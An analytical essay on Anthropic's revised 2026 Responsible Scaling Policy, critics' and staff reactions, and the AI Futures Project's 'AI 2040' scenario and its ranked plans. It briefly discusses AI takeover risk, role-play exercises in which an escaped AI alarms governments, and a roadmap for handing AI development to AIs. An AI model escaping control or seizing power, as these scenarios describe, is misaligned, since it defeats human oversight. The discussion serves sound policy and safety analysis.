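The new RSP has two lists of safeguards, one for Anthropic and one for the industry, which differ most over AI that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that nobody could use it to cause a catastrophe, not even users backed by powerful states or malicious insiders up to the chief executive. The developer should also argue that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, thorough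 records of its AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behavior and published reports on the results. A company could do all of this well and still be unable to make the argument that Anthropic recommends.

Anthropic's change concerns future dangers and did not weaken any safeguard already in place. The company promises to keep its protections against people with basic technical training who want help making chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. GovAI explains that Anthropic used to start from a high standard, which it could lower if its rivals fell short. It now starts from a lower standard, which it will raise if its rivals do well or if it has a clear lead.

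The company also promises two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists its safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and the company will publicly grade its progress toward them. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it will assess the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explain why the benefits justify that danger.

If Anthropic concludes that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and goes ahead partly because its rivals pose similar dangers, it must compare itself with those rivals in the report and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose the directors. METR proposed in 2023 that a company racing without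 adequate safeguards should admit it, and Anthropic's policy revives part of that proposal. Anthropic would make the admission in public, which METR did not ask for, but it need not exhaust the alternatives first. GovAI doubts that a report of unacceptable risk would cause as much alarm as a pause if the company carries on anyway.

Appendix A contains the promises that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

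| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no rival soon will | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay as needed until it at least matches those rivals' overall reduction of risk |
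| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The appendix contains no promise to delay in a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation Anthropic says it wants to prepare for. The promises it does make to delay require evidence that the company may not have. If two equally advanced developers adopted the appendix and neither knew how careful the other was, both could keep racing without breaking a promise, even if each would gladly have slowed down if the other did too.

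Karnofsky concedes that this part of the policy signals intentions and does not solve the coordination problem. He did not want Anthropic to promise to pause whenever it lacked evidence about its rivals, because that might force it into a damaging delay that nobody thought wise. His worry is reasonable, but the two developers still face the same problem.

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. After readers of version 3.0 asked for clarification, Anthropic (2026) explained that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In version 3.4, effective July 8, Anthropic goes a little further and says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover. This commits Anthropic to little, since any company is free to consider pausing.

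Other revisions had more substance. Version 3.2 let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 narrowed access to complete Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the information had become too sensitive to share widely.

Anthropic also redefined "highly capable". A model now qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably because of automation. The second test would not be met if AI only kept progress from slowing, no matter how much of the work it did. Anthropic excludes that case because it wants to detect a runaway acceleration. But the company decides when its strictest promises apply, and it has adjusted the definition more than once.

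### What the staff had said

In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka of LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company in advance. They told him to hold Anthropic to it. Some said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Habryka replied that this protection was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the standard before having to meet it. He says many of them told him he must be bad at thinking about computer security.

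In one such exchange, held publicly in 2023, a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear and quoted the company's commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Hubinger now says he meant only that the RSP stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, which stood at about 0% by April 2026.

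Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, thought Habryka had picked a bad example but was right in general. He told critics that much of the RSP's original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgment and included himself in the criticism. Thomas had reason to defend his employer, so his admission is good evidence that staff had presented the RSP as binding.

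Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression, but argues that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, which had always contained an exception for reckless rivals. He thought of the original as a first version and would have pushed for a much less ambitious one if he had known people would treat it as sacred. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky himself was clear and consistent. But this is a better defense of Karnofsky than of the company, because Habryka's complaint is about what other employees said.

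Habryka calls the old RSP unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people should hold the company accountable for breaking its promise. He would like Anthropic to stop building more powerful models and to campaign for a pause, but he does not base this on the old RSP.

The promise may have contributed to the race while it lasted. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, accused Anthropic and its staff of using it to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to tougher rules. Thomas agreed that it had played some role in recruitment, but thought the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. He denied that the promise was meant to prevent regulation, and said the aim had been to show that such commitments worked so that governments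 would write them into law.

The 2023 criticism of RSPs complicates the case against the new policy. If the promise made racing look acceptable by reassuring people, as those critics said, then dropping it should have made racing look worse. Some critics did welcome the candor. A person can consistently believe that the promise reassured recruits and that dropping it discourages other companies, since these are different audiences. But anyone who thought the promise was always empty needs to explain how dropping it could do harm.

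### Targets out of reach

Karnofsky's best argument for the rewrite is that the old promise was distorting Anthropic's judgment of its own models. He thinks the RSP worked well when it set a target that was hard but achievable. For example, it required Anthropic to stop people from tricking Claude into helping with biological weapons. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate on this, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something like the RSP.

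The next targets were different. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would be dangerous enough to need protection from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had written that its highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible". Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope that the models never became dangerous enough to need that protection.

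If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed one of these lines, it would have had to stop, so Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe that the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But the danger was real, because pressure from above is most likely to affect a result that depends on somebody's opinion. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but admitted that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

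The company can relieve such pressure either by reducing the penalty for an unwelcome finding or by letting someone else make the finding. Anthropic has mostly reduced the penalty. Karnofsky favors outside review and says the company is working toward it, but he was reluctant to require it soon because Anthropic had little experience with it and many potential reviewers have friends or donors at the company. Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk.

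A finding of high risk could still alarm customers and investors, and a finding that a model is highly capable could still oblige a company in the lead to delay. The new policy should produce more honest reports than the old one, but it requires Anthropic to do much less when those reports are unfavorable.

Karnofsky's argument also applies only to promises that are hard to keep. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its Roadmap, or promised to get board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. Neither promise would have required a breakthrough in computer security or given anyone much reason to skew a risk assessment.

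### Whether a true message can do harm

Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he thought the new policy would make others less willing to make sacrifices and embolden those who want to go ahead whatever happens. "Endorsing race logic and the impossibility of cooperation has its consequences," he wrote. He pointed out that the old exception applied only if another developer had crossed a dangerous line or was about to, whereas Anthropic was now willing to cross one first.

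One commenter on Karnofsky's post worried that if no company had to prove its risks were low before releasing a model, releasing without that proof would become standard in the industry. Another doubted that Anthropic could persuade others to adopt recommendations it did not follow itself.

Karnofsky thought regulators might react by concluding that the companies' talk of safety means little, since the companies don't plan to do what they themselves recommend. Or they might conclude that the companies can't keep the risks low without regulation, and that governments must step in. He thought both conclusions were mostly true. He believed no leading company was going to pause for long because of such a policy, so he saw little value in helping regulators believe otherwise.

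This is a good answer to a charge of deception, but a true message can still shift a norm. A worker who truthfully announces that he won't strike alone may discourage colleagues who would have followed him, and his announcement is true only because he has decided not to strike alone. Likewise, when Anthropic said that it would not commit to stopping alone, it was announcing a choice as well as reporting a fact about AI companies. Karnofsky can reply that the company would never have stopped anyway, but some of its employees had told Habryka that it was ready to. If they meant it, the new policy may have changed what they were prepared to do.

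Both reactions that Karnofsky foresaw soon appeared, though not among regulators. Chris Painter of METR called the change more evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quoted Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The rest of the headline called the promise basically pointless in those circumstances. Someone who read only the headline would learn that a company known for caution had given up on stopping alone, but not that it wanted regulation. These reactions show what people concluded, but not that anyone became less willing to act.

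Karnofsky had written that the case for strict commitments might be different if slowing AI down had strong and broad support, but that it didn't. Another commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, replied that developers help create or destroy that support. He wanted Dario Amodei to say loudly that a pause was possible and desirable, instead of disparaging the idea in his essays. He thought Anthropic should be "screaming from the rooftops" that its incentives were forcing it to abandon things that were good for human survival.

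Anthropic did say in the policy that third parties should govern all the relevant developers, and in the announcement Anthropic (2026) described government engagement as "both necessary and achievable". McInnis could fairly answer that this is a long way from screaming. Karnofsky's tone was also more cheerful than many readers liked. He was sad about the politics, but he regarded that as old news and was excited about the policy. Those readers seem to have objected to the same blasé tone that Shlegeris had come to regret in himself. GovAI was more sympathetic, but still thought Anthropic was doing less to get stronger regulation than its own argument required.

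Later events partly support both sides. In June, Anthropic called for the option to pause, and in July, Amodei signed the employees' letter asking for the means to slow down. If the February policy weakened people's willingness to act together, it did not weaken it enough to prevent these steps. But the signers complained of the pressure on each company not to slow down alone, which is also Anthropic's reason for the new policy. They did not argue that a company should stop by itself. If the new policy weakened a norm, it was probably that one, and the letter is not evidence that the norm survived.

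### Whether regulation follows practice

Karnofsky had noticed in policy discussions that officials care enormously about whether a safety measure can be adopted without slowing the industry. He concluded that governments can much more easily require what developers already do than something new. He therefore argued that companies should adopt as many useful measures as they can without losing speed, so that governments can later require them of everyone.

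Mowshowitz thought this argument worked against Karnofsky. If legislators copy companies' commitments into law, a company that commits to less leaves them less to copy. Karnofsky could reply that legislators copy what companies do, not what they promise, and that no company regularly paused. If so, legislators lost nothing they could have used when Anthropic dropped its promise.

But the European Union's Code of Practice suggests that governments sometimes copy promises too, even before anyone has acted on them. When Karnofsky wrote that no government was close to requiring pauses under certain circumstances, a commenter pointed out that the Code already tells a developer not to proceed with a model unless it has judged the risks acceptable. Company policies like the RSP were a foundation for the European rules, even though Anthropic's promise had never made it pause.

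The Code also limits the damage, since Anthropic handles its legal obligations in a separate document and can't escape its duties under the Code by rewriting a voluntary policy. The critics' argument is more worrying for future laws. A legislator who wants mandatory pauses can no longer cite Anthropic as a company that has promised to pause. They can cite its recommendations for the industry, which Karnofsky says governments should enforce if the political will appears, but a lobbyist will reply that even Anthropic does not follow them on its own.

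The claim that "regulation follows practice" therefore supports the critics' position on pauses at least as much as Karnofsky's. It supports his position on measures such as Risk Reports, which companies can adopt without giving up much and which legislators could copy once several companies had adopted them.

### Rivals and the offer of a draw

Karnofsky also said that pausing alone would not do much good. He believed that some companies not far behind the leaders, which he declined to name, would see a pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, it would make Anthropic look deluded and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit.

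His main reason is that evidence of danger tends to be ambiguous. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards against biological weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company in this position can't honestly call its model safe or persuade others that it is dangerous. The old RSP would have required a pause around the time Anthropic began to worry, possibly long before others did.

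This is a strong objection to a pause with a fixed trigger, but a weaker one to pausing in general. GovAI thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have galvanized action. Nobody knows who is right, because no leading developer has paused for long. Karnofsky accepts that pausing could be the right choice in some future circumstances and has described them in a private document, which he may adapt for publication. Until he does, outsiders can't hold him to those conditions, just as they can't hold Joe Carlsmith to his unstated conditions for leaving Anthropic.

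Karnofsky also explains the race differently from Anthropic, his employer. Anthropic blames a "collective action problem", in which developers would be safer if they all held back but a company that does so alone falls behind. Karnofsky doubts that some of the companies want to hold back at all, so he does not see the race as a coordination problem. Promises that developers could verify might be enough if each were willing to stop when the others did, but only governments can stop a developer that is unwilling on any terms. Karnofsky's view therefore makes regulation even more important than Anthropic's does, which strengthens McInnis's complaint that the company should have campaigned harder for it.

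Karnofsky also argues for staying in the race because the leader is the "most credible party to offer or advocate a draw". A chess player who offers a draw while winning gives something up, so the offer doesn't look like an attempt to avoid losing. Karnofsky adds that rivals may be more willing to accept a pause backed by regulation if they don't expect to win without it. If Anthropic paused alone, it would lose its lead and with it the power to make the offer.

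The comparison with chess is flawed because a draw gives both players half a point, while a pause freezes everyone in place, which favors whoever is ahead. People often suspect market leaders that ask for regulation of wanting to shut out competitors, and they suspected the same of the employees who signed the July letter. The leader may look less desperate than a losing company, but not necessarily less selfish.

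The argument also depends on Anthropic having a large lead. Rivals will accept a pause to avoid losing only if they expect to lose, and Karnofsky says that some are not far behind. To lengthen its lead, Anthropic would have to build more powerful models faster, which would use up time that an agreement was supposed to provide. It would always have a reason to wait until its lead was a little longer. A leader that seriously meant to offer a pause could say in advance when and on what terms.

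Anthropic made something like an offer that summer, when it was at or near the front of the race, and OpenAI endorsed the same letter. This fits Karnofsky's argument fairly well. But the letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and it came soon after the OpenAI break-in, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic's position affected the letter's reception. A company that had kept its promise to pause might have been received just as well.

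### Racing as a recommendation

Anthropic presents racing as something careless rivals may force on it. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, went further. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that voluntary slowdowns were a nice idea in 2024, when they might have been small steps toward an international agreement, but that they could no longer plausibly lead to one. He said, "In the strategic landscape of 2026, racing is the right move". He thought racing was best for most people now alive as well as for profits.

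Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, replied that he endorsed "the top", which Mowshowitz took to mean a paragraph of davidad's comments. As Mowshowitz arranges them, the top paragraph is about voluntary commitments, and the remark about racing comes lower down. Bowman therefore seems to have agreed that such commitments were no longer promising, without saying whether racing was right. The rest of his reply fits this reading. He said that Anthropic had misjudged what the political environment would be like, called this sad, and argued that the new commitments still had some force. It would be unfair to quote him as an advocate of racing.

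Halt advocates fear that contingency plans will lead safety researchers to publicly recommend racing, as davidad did. But davidad credited his view to changes in the world since 2024, and he already agreed with the policy in the new RSP when he commented on it. There is no sign that the RSP led him to that view.

### What other developers did

GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Eleven other companies had adopted safety frameworks since 2023, many modeled on Anthropic's. Karnofsky hoped they would copy the new version, with its Risk Reports and Roadmaps. A policy's text can't ensure that those documents are good, but he thought outsiders could compare them and press the worse companies to improve.

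An independent analysis called Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision an improvement, so it is not an example of what GovAI feared, though one revision can't settle the matter. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had made some of their safeguards depend on their rivals' behavior about a year before Anthropic's rewrite, so Anthropic's decision can't have caused that.

If another developer drops a promise to pause, the timing alone won't show that it followed Anthropic's example. Commercial pressure and the hostility to regulation that Anthropic complains of affect every company, so several could weaken their policies for the same reasons. Better evidence would be a company citing Anthropic's decision, or its staff reporting that the decision had settled an argument in favor of weaker rules.

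In March 2026, GovAI knew of no other leading developer that explained its decisions to proceed in as structured a way as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. If another company starts to publish something similar, it may be following the law rather than Anthropic's example, because the information in these reports largely matches what California and the European Union already expect companies to provide.

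Anthropic's behavior may provide a clearer test. Karnofsky says the company gave up its promise so that it could decide more sensibly when to stop, but Mowshowitz expects it to use its rivals as an excuse for almost never stopping. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic takes a long pause that seriously hurts the company.

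## AI 2040 and its ranked alternatives, July 2026

On July 9, 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that sets out a plan for ending the AI race, followed by a ranking of less preferred plans for living with the race. Anthropic's new policy, by contrast, is mainly about what one company will do while the race continues. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists the scenario's six authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, predicted disaster. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes the new scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction" and as "the least bad plan we currently know of".

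### Five options for a president

In the story, AI is the main issue in the 2028 US presidential election, and the winner has to decide what to do about it. Kokotajlo went through the president's options in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded later in July.

| Plan | What the United States does | How the authors judge it |
|---|---|---|
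| S: shut it all down | Joins other major countries in banning AI research | A serious proposal, but the agreement would probably break down |
| A: coordinated slowdown | Agrees with China on a slow, verified path to superintelligence in 2040 | The best plan they know of, with a 5–20% chance of happening |
| B: fight China | Spends its lead on safety and sabotages Chinese AI to make the lead last | A few months for safety, plus the danger of escalation |
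| C: burn the lead | Slows down only as far as it can without losing to China | A few months for safety at most |
| D: race | Lets the companies go as fast as they can | People would more likely than not lose control of AI |

Under Plan A, the two countries would forbid companies to let automated AI research accelerate out of control. They would make the companies publish their research methods, let developers elsewhere catch up, and arrange to destroy the newest data centers if the deal collapsed. AI would reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and stay there while people and AIs worked on alignment. Life would still change fast. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans would have jobs, and most people would live on a share of the wealth that AI produced. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan.

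Greenblatt's 2025 tiers used some of the same letters for different plans. His Plan D was for a small team inside a careless company, whereas Plan D in AI 2040 is the race. None of AI 2040's five options is for Buck Shlegeris's ten insiders, because all five are choices for a president.

### How the ranking changes the message

In his post on the ten insiders, Shlegeris mentions only in passing that he dislikes the situation. AI 2040 states its preference in its title and also explains how the worse options come about. In the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, the United States negotiates with China but won't let China verify American compliance, so the talks fail and a race follows from a decision the president could have made differently.

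This weakens the first premise of the normalization argument, that a contingency plan presents reckless development as an expected condition with a workable response. AI 2040 does expect something worse than Plan A, which it gives at most a 20% chance. But it presents the race as a mistake and says the responses to it don't work well.

How people remember a plan may matter more than its contents. Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that most people who discussed Plan A would never read it. They would reduce it to a few sentences, starting with the claims that AI development should slow down and that this requires a deal with China. His list included none of the race options. Axios' *First look* (2026), published on launch day, fits his prediction because it describes the slowdown and leaves out Plans B, C and D. It also quotes Larsen calling the present course a "really scary status quo", which describes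 the race without making it sound acceptable. Halt advocates fear that readers will forget which option a planner prefers, but that preference is the part of AI 2040 people are most likely to remember.

Shlegeris called AI 2040 the best summary of "the spectrum of possible plans for preventing catastrophe from AI". An author with far less time could borrow the format. For example, a post about ten insiders could open with a few lines on what their company and government should do instead, so a reader who stopped there would at least know what the author wanted.

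A ranking can still lower standards, and AI 2040 may do this with its top-ranked plan. Kokotajlo's 15% is in the middle of the 10–20% range that Shlegeris had called totally unacceptable in 2023, and Kokotajlo himself compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. But the scenario is hopeful in tone. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favorable review, found that the scenario's "vibes" suggest the handover of control to AIs in 2040 will go well, although AI 2040 seems careful not to call that decision wise. Compared with a race that will probably end in disaster, a gamble at these odds can look like a good outcome.

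One reader accused the scenario of something like normalization. In the AI Futures Project's discussion thread on LessWrong, the reader thanked the authors and linked to a response whose title was a call not to normalize a permanent underclass, even a rich one. The response was about the epilogue, which describes life after superintelligence arrives, so the complaint concerned the future the authors recommend, not the races they warn against.

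The policy writer Séb Krier objected that scenarios in general blur description, prediction and recommendation into one story, and that the detail makes the story seem more coherent than it is. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says its authors wish they had kept these apart better but consider the problem inherent in the format. They had written a supplement to explain which parts were which. A reader who misses it might think the authors accept the racing in the scenario's early years or expect the deal with China.

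### Advice for a company in the race

The project also published detailed advice for one of the worse options, in a supplement called the alignment roadmap. One of the authors explained in the AI Futures Project's thread that the roadmap is written for Plan C and assumes much less time than Plan A would provide. It advises a hypothetical responsible company that leads its rivals by a year at most and can't rely on anyone else to slow down.

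The roadmap advises this company to keep developing AI, under close guard, until its models can do most of the remaining safety research. The company should then stop making them more capable and use most of its lead to find out whether it can trust them. If it can, it should let them take over building and managing their successors. Along the way, it should use its AIs to gain more time, for example by having them design ways to verify an international agreement and collect evidence of danger that might persuade governments to act.

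The roadmap also warns that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely result of following it, and that real companies will probably do something less sensible. It considers whether the leading company should simply stop and let its rivals overtake it. It says a chief executive probably wouldn't agree to this, but people may look back on it as the obviously moral choice.

All this is hard to read as approval of racing, but a halt advocate can still object to the advice itself. A company that follows the roadmap normally keeps going until its AIs are powerful enough to do the safety work, on the theory that a pause is most useful when the AIs can help. The company can therefore race for years, pass up every earlier chance to stop, and say the whole time that it is following the safety community's plan. A defender of the roadmap would reply that such a company was going to race anyway, and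 that an earlier pause would use up a lead of a few months before it could do much good.

Nobody in the AI Futures Project's long discussion thread complained that the roadmap made Plan C more acceptable. Critics mostly attacked Plan A. For example, they doubted that regulators could slow the search for better algorithms, or that the economy could grow as fast as it does in the scenario. One commenter did ask why Anthropic captured so much of the world's computing power in Plans C and D. But the AI Futures Project considers that race a disaster, so showing Anthropic in the lead does little to promote the company.

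The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the advice is harmless. Mowshowitz noted that the authors had put a lot of effort into parts of the project that almost nobody would see, and a technical supplement is probably one of them. The people who read the roadmap are likely to work for AI companies or advise them, and they have little reason to say in a comment thread that a plan has made them more comfortable.

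### An audience that may not listen

Axios asked, in effect, why AI 2040 proposed a deal that a gridlocked Congress and two suspicious governments would probably reject. Kokotajlo answered that it was still good to "recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

A recommendation that nobody follows today can change what people ask for later, and someone has to describe the better course before anyone can choose it. That is a good reason to publish Plan A, but it doesn't support publishing advice on Plan C, which AI 2040 itself says would not be good. Anyone who writes such advice starts from what the audience will accept and looks for the best option within that limit, as Shlegeris did for his ten insiders.

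The principle's point about the audience does not apply to conditional advice. Someone could still stretch the principle to cover such advice, arguing that it would be good for a company determined to race to spend its lead on safety, so a planner should recommend that too. But advice on Plan C helps mainly if a racing company listens to it. If none does, publishing it may still reduce political will somewhat, and under the break-even test there is hardly any benefit to offset that loss.

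Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours a better argument for studying the worse options. He expects people to muddle through and doesn't think events will follow any plan exactly. But he thinks the chance of success depends a lot on how many possibilities people have thought through beforehand, as it does in war. The argument applies to Plan C as much as to Plan A. But armies don't usually publish their plans for retreat, so it supports preparing plans more than publishing them.

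Scott Alexander gave another reason in *Introducing Plan A*, using Milton Friedman's argument that a crisis favors whoever has a plan ready. That argument is also a reason to be careful with the worse options. A frightened government might choose Plan A, but it might also choose Plan B, which involves sabotaging a nuclear power and is the easiest to start because it doesn't require China's consent.

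Kokotajlo's principle also calls into question the ranking at the top of the list. In Mowshowitz's summary, AI 2040 argues against Plan S on the grounds that a shutdown would be unstable and that governments would be hard to persuade. Instability is a fair objection under the principle, since an agreement that soon collapses may not be good at all. But the principle excludes the objection about persuading governments, because it amounts to saying that the audience probably won't listen.

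### The race with China

Plan A depends on treating AI as a contest between the United States and China that both would be better off ending. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique the scenario while it was being written, challenged this framing because he expected other kinds of disruption. In Mowshowitz's account of the exchange, Larsen replied that people already think and talk about AI as a race, especially in Washington, and that a plan has to acknowledge this. Mowshowitz has opposed the framing for years but agreed with Larsen. He thought most readers would find a scenario unrealistic if it ignored the distrust between the two countries.

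Larsen's reply works if officials already see AI as a race with China, because another scenario that describes it that way adds little to what they believe. But a commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* thought most politicians don't see it that way. The commenter wrote that AI and China are "two completely separate issues" in a politician's mind, and that the scenario assumes that by 2028 political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's habit of connecting them. If the commenter is right, a widely read scenario could teach the race framing to people who didn't have it.

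Larsen was probably thinking of officials who work on AI, and the commenter was probably thinking of an ordinary candidate for office, so both could be right. If so, the framing does more harm in a story meant to reach millions than in a briefing for specialists. AI 2040 is closer to such a story, and someone has already turned it into a comic.

By the end of July, Kokotajlo had partly moved away from the idea that the two countries must slow down together. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argued that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so a US slowdown would slow China too. If he is right, American companies lose much of their usual excuse for racing. A scenario that began with US regulation would have been less open to Ngo's objection, because it would have shown the leading country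 slowing down before its rival had promised anything.

### A slowdown or a shutdown

Kokotajlo prefers Plan A to Plan S mainly because a shutdown would not last forever. When it ended, AI development would resume at full speed, and the world might have gained little from the delay. *Introducing Plan A* supports this with the history of arms control. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for a few decades before tensions over Ukraine ended them, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Alexander concludes that governments should get what they want out of an agreement within a decade or two.

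*Plan A by AI 2040* also warns about secret projects. It estimates that a country could hide about 1.5% of existing AI chips and would then need more than a decade to build something decisive. Public projects can stay ahead of a hidden one under Plan A because they continue, but under Plan S they stop while it catches up. Plan A would also deliver enormous wealth, which should help keep voters' support. The paper cites a $45,000 payment to citizens in 2032 and doubts that a shutdown, with its much slower growth, would be as politically stable.

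The authors are not very confident in any of their objections to Plan S. Kokotajlo concedes that a shutdown might do even more than Plan A to keep a few people from seizing power through AI. He told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to something like Plan S if it proved more feasible and stable. He added that nobody really knows what will be feasible, because politicians often reverse themselves within two years. In the AI Futures Project's thread, one of the authors wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

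Some commenters thought they could fix the shutdown's main weakness. One proposed that the shutdown include destroying many AI chips, the factories that make them, and the machines in those factories. If the agreement then collapsed, the commenter estimated, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild and catch up, which would give them time to negotiate a new one. An author replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a hidden project would gain a larger advantage in a world with few chips. The commenter thought such a project would probably be found and bombed.

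Plan S also suffers from its presentation, because readers are comparing a sketch with a finished Plan A. One of the authors admitted that the short scenarios were less detailed and said that they "trailed off" without reaching a definite outcome. Another commenter noticed that Plan S, as written, apparently let companies keep making more and better chips. If the shutdown later collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster, and the commenter thought this might make the shutdown do more harm than good. Krier had complained that it is not very hard to design a scenario that favors a particular outcome. The authors replied that a coherent scenario is very hard to design, which is true, but they did that work only for Plan A.

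*AI 2040* could have drawn on a fuller plan for a halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Nate Soares works, had published one in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips to prevent cheating. MIRI thought the halt might have to last for decades. Much of this is also in Plan A, which according to one commenter begins with a temporary full shutdown. A government that could verify one agreement would have most of what it needed for the other.

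That overlap helps explain how Soares can hope that Plan A leads to Plan S. He called AI 2040 the best concrete vision of a positive future he had ever seen, but he expects people who work with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be more likely to press on than to accept this. In his view, they would heed the warnings and change to Plan S only if they were unusually competent and lucky.

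The project has run about 100 role-playing exercises, which lend some support to both his hope and his fear. In one, AIs at several companies told everyone who would listen that they didn't think they could align the next generation, and recommended a pause. The players in charge of the companies ordered them to go faster. In three or four others, an escaped AI frightened governments into shutting down most data centers and planning a slow, transparent restart. In those games, something like Plan A followed the shutdown, the reverse of the order Soares imagines. The players were guessing at what real leaders would do, and most of the exercises began with a race already under way.

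Soares did not object to the ranking, but other halt advocates have reason to. An official who opposes a halt can point out that even people this frightened of superintelligence prefer a slowdown. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* wrote that the momentum of recent weeks pointed much more toward Plan S and asked why nobody was using that momentum. The commenter also called handing control to AIs in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent". The reply was that a ban on AI progress couldn't last for millennia. That may be true, but it doesn't settle what campaigners should ask for this year, and a 30-year ban would still outlast Plan A's timetable.

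The launch coverage suggests that the worry is justified. Axios reported that, according to the researchers, people can't stave off superintelligence and can only slow it down. AI 2040 does not go nearly that far. It lists a shutdown as a serious option, and Kokotajlo was willing to consider switching to it. But a reporter with early access to the scenario still presented its message as the belief that halt advocates most want to prevent, that a halt is impossible. The race options can't have caused this, since the article never mentions them. The message came from the plan that AI 2040 recommends, which was supposed to be safe from the charge of normalization.

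AI 2040 could reduce this risk by stating near the top, as Kokotajlo did in his interview, that its authors might support a shutdown if one looked achievable and likely to last. Writing out Plan S as fully as Plan A would also help. The choice between the two plans hardly matters for the many people who will remember only that AI development should slow down, because that message supports both. It matters a great deal to the few who would draft an agreement, who are also the most likely to read the details.

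## Evidence on whether describing a race encourages one

The Axios article on AI 2040 suggests that a plan can leave readers more resigned to the race than its authors are, but it doesn't show whether resigned readers behave differently. The best-known evidence that describing bad conduct can spread it comes from a national park in Arizona.

Social psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, which are what people commonly approve or disapprove of. *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues, 2006) explains that people follow descriptive norms because others' behavior is a clue to what works, and injunctive norms because they want approval and fear censure. Both kinds affect behavior mainly when people are paying attention to them. An official who condemns a vice as widespread may therefore leave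 the audience noticing only that many people do it.

### Signs in the Petrified Forest

Visitors to Petrified Forest National Park sometimes take home pieces of fossilized wood. Over five weeks, Cialdini and colleagues put up one of four signs at the start of paths through the park and laid out 20 pieces of wood along each path. They came back two hours later to count the missing pieces. The study covered 2,655 visitors.

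| Message on the sign | Type of norm | Pieces taken |
|---|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | Injunctive | 5 of 300 (1.7%) |
| Please leave the wood | Injunctive | 16 of 300 (5.3%) |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | Descriptive | 15 of 300 (5.0%) |
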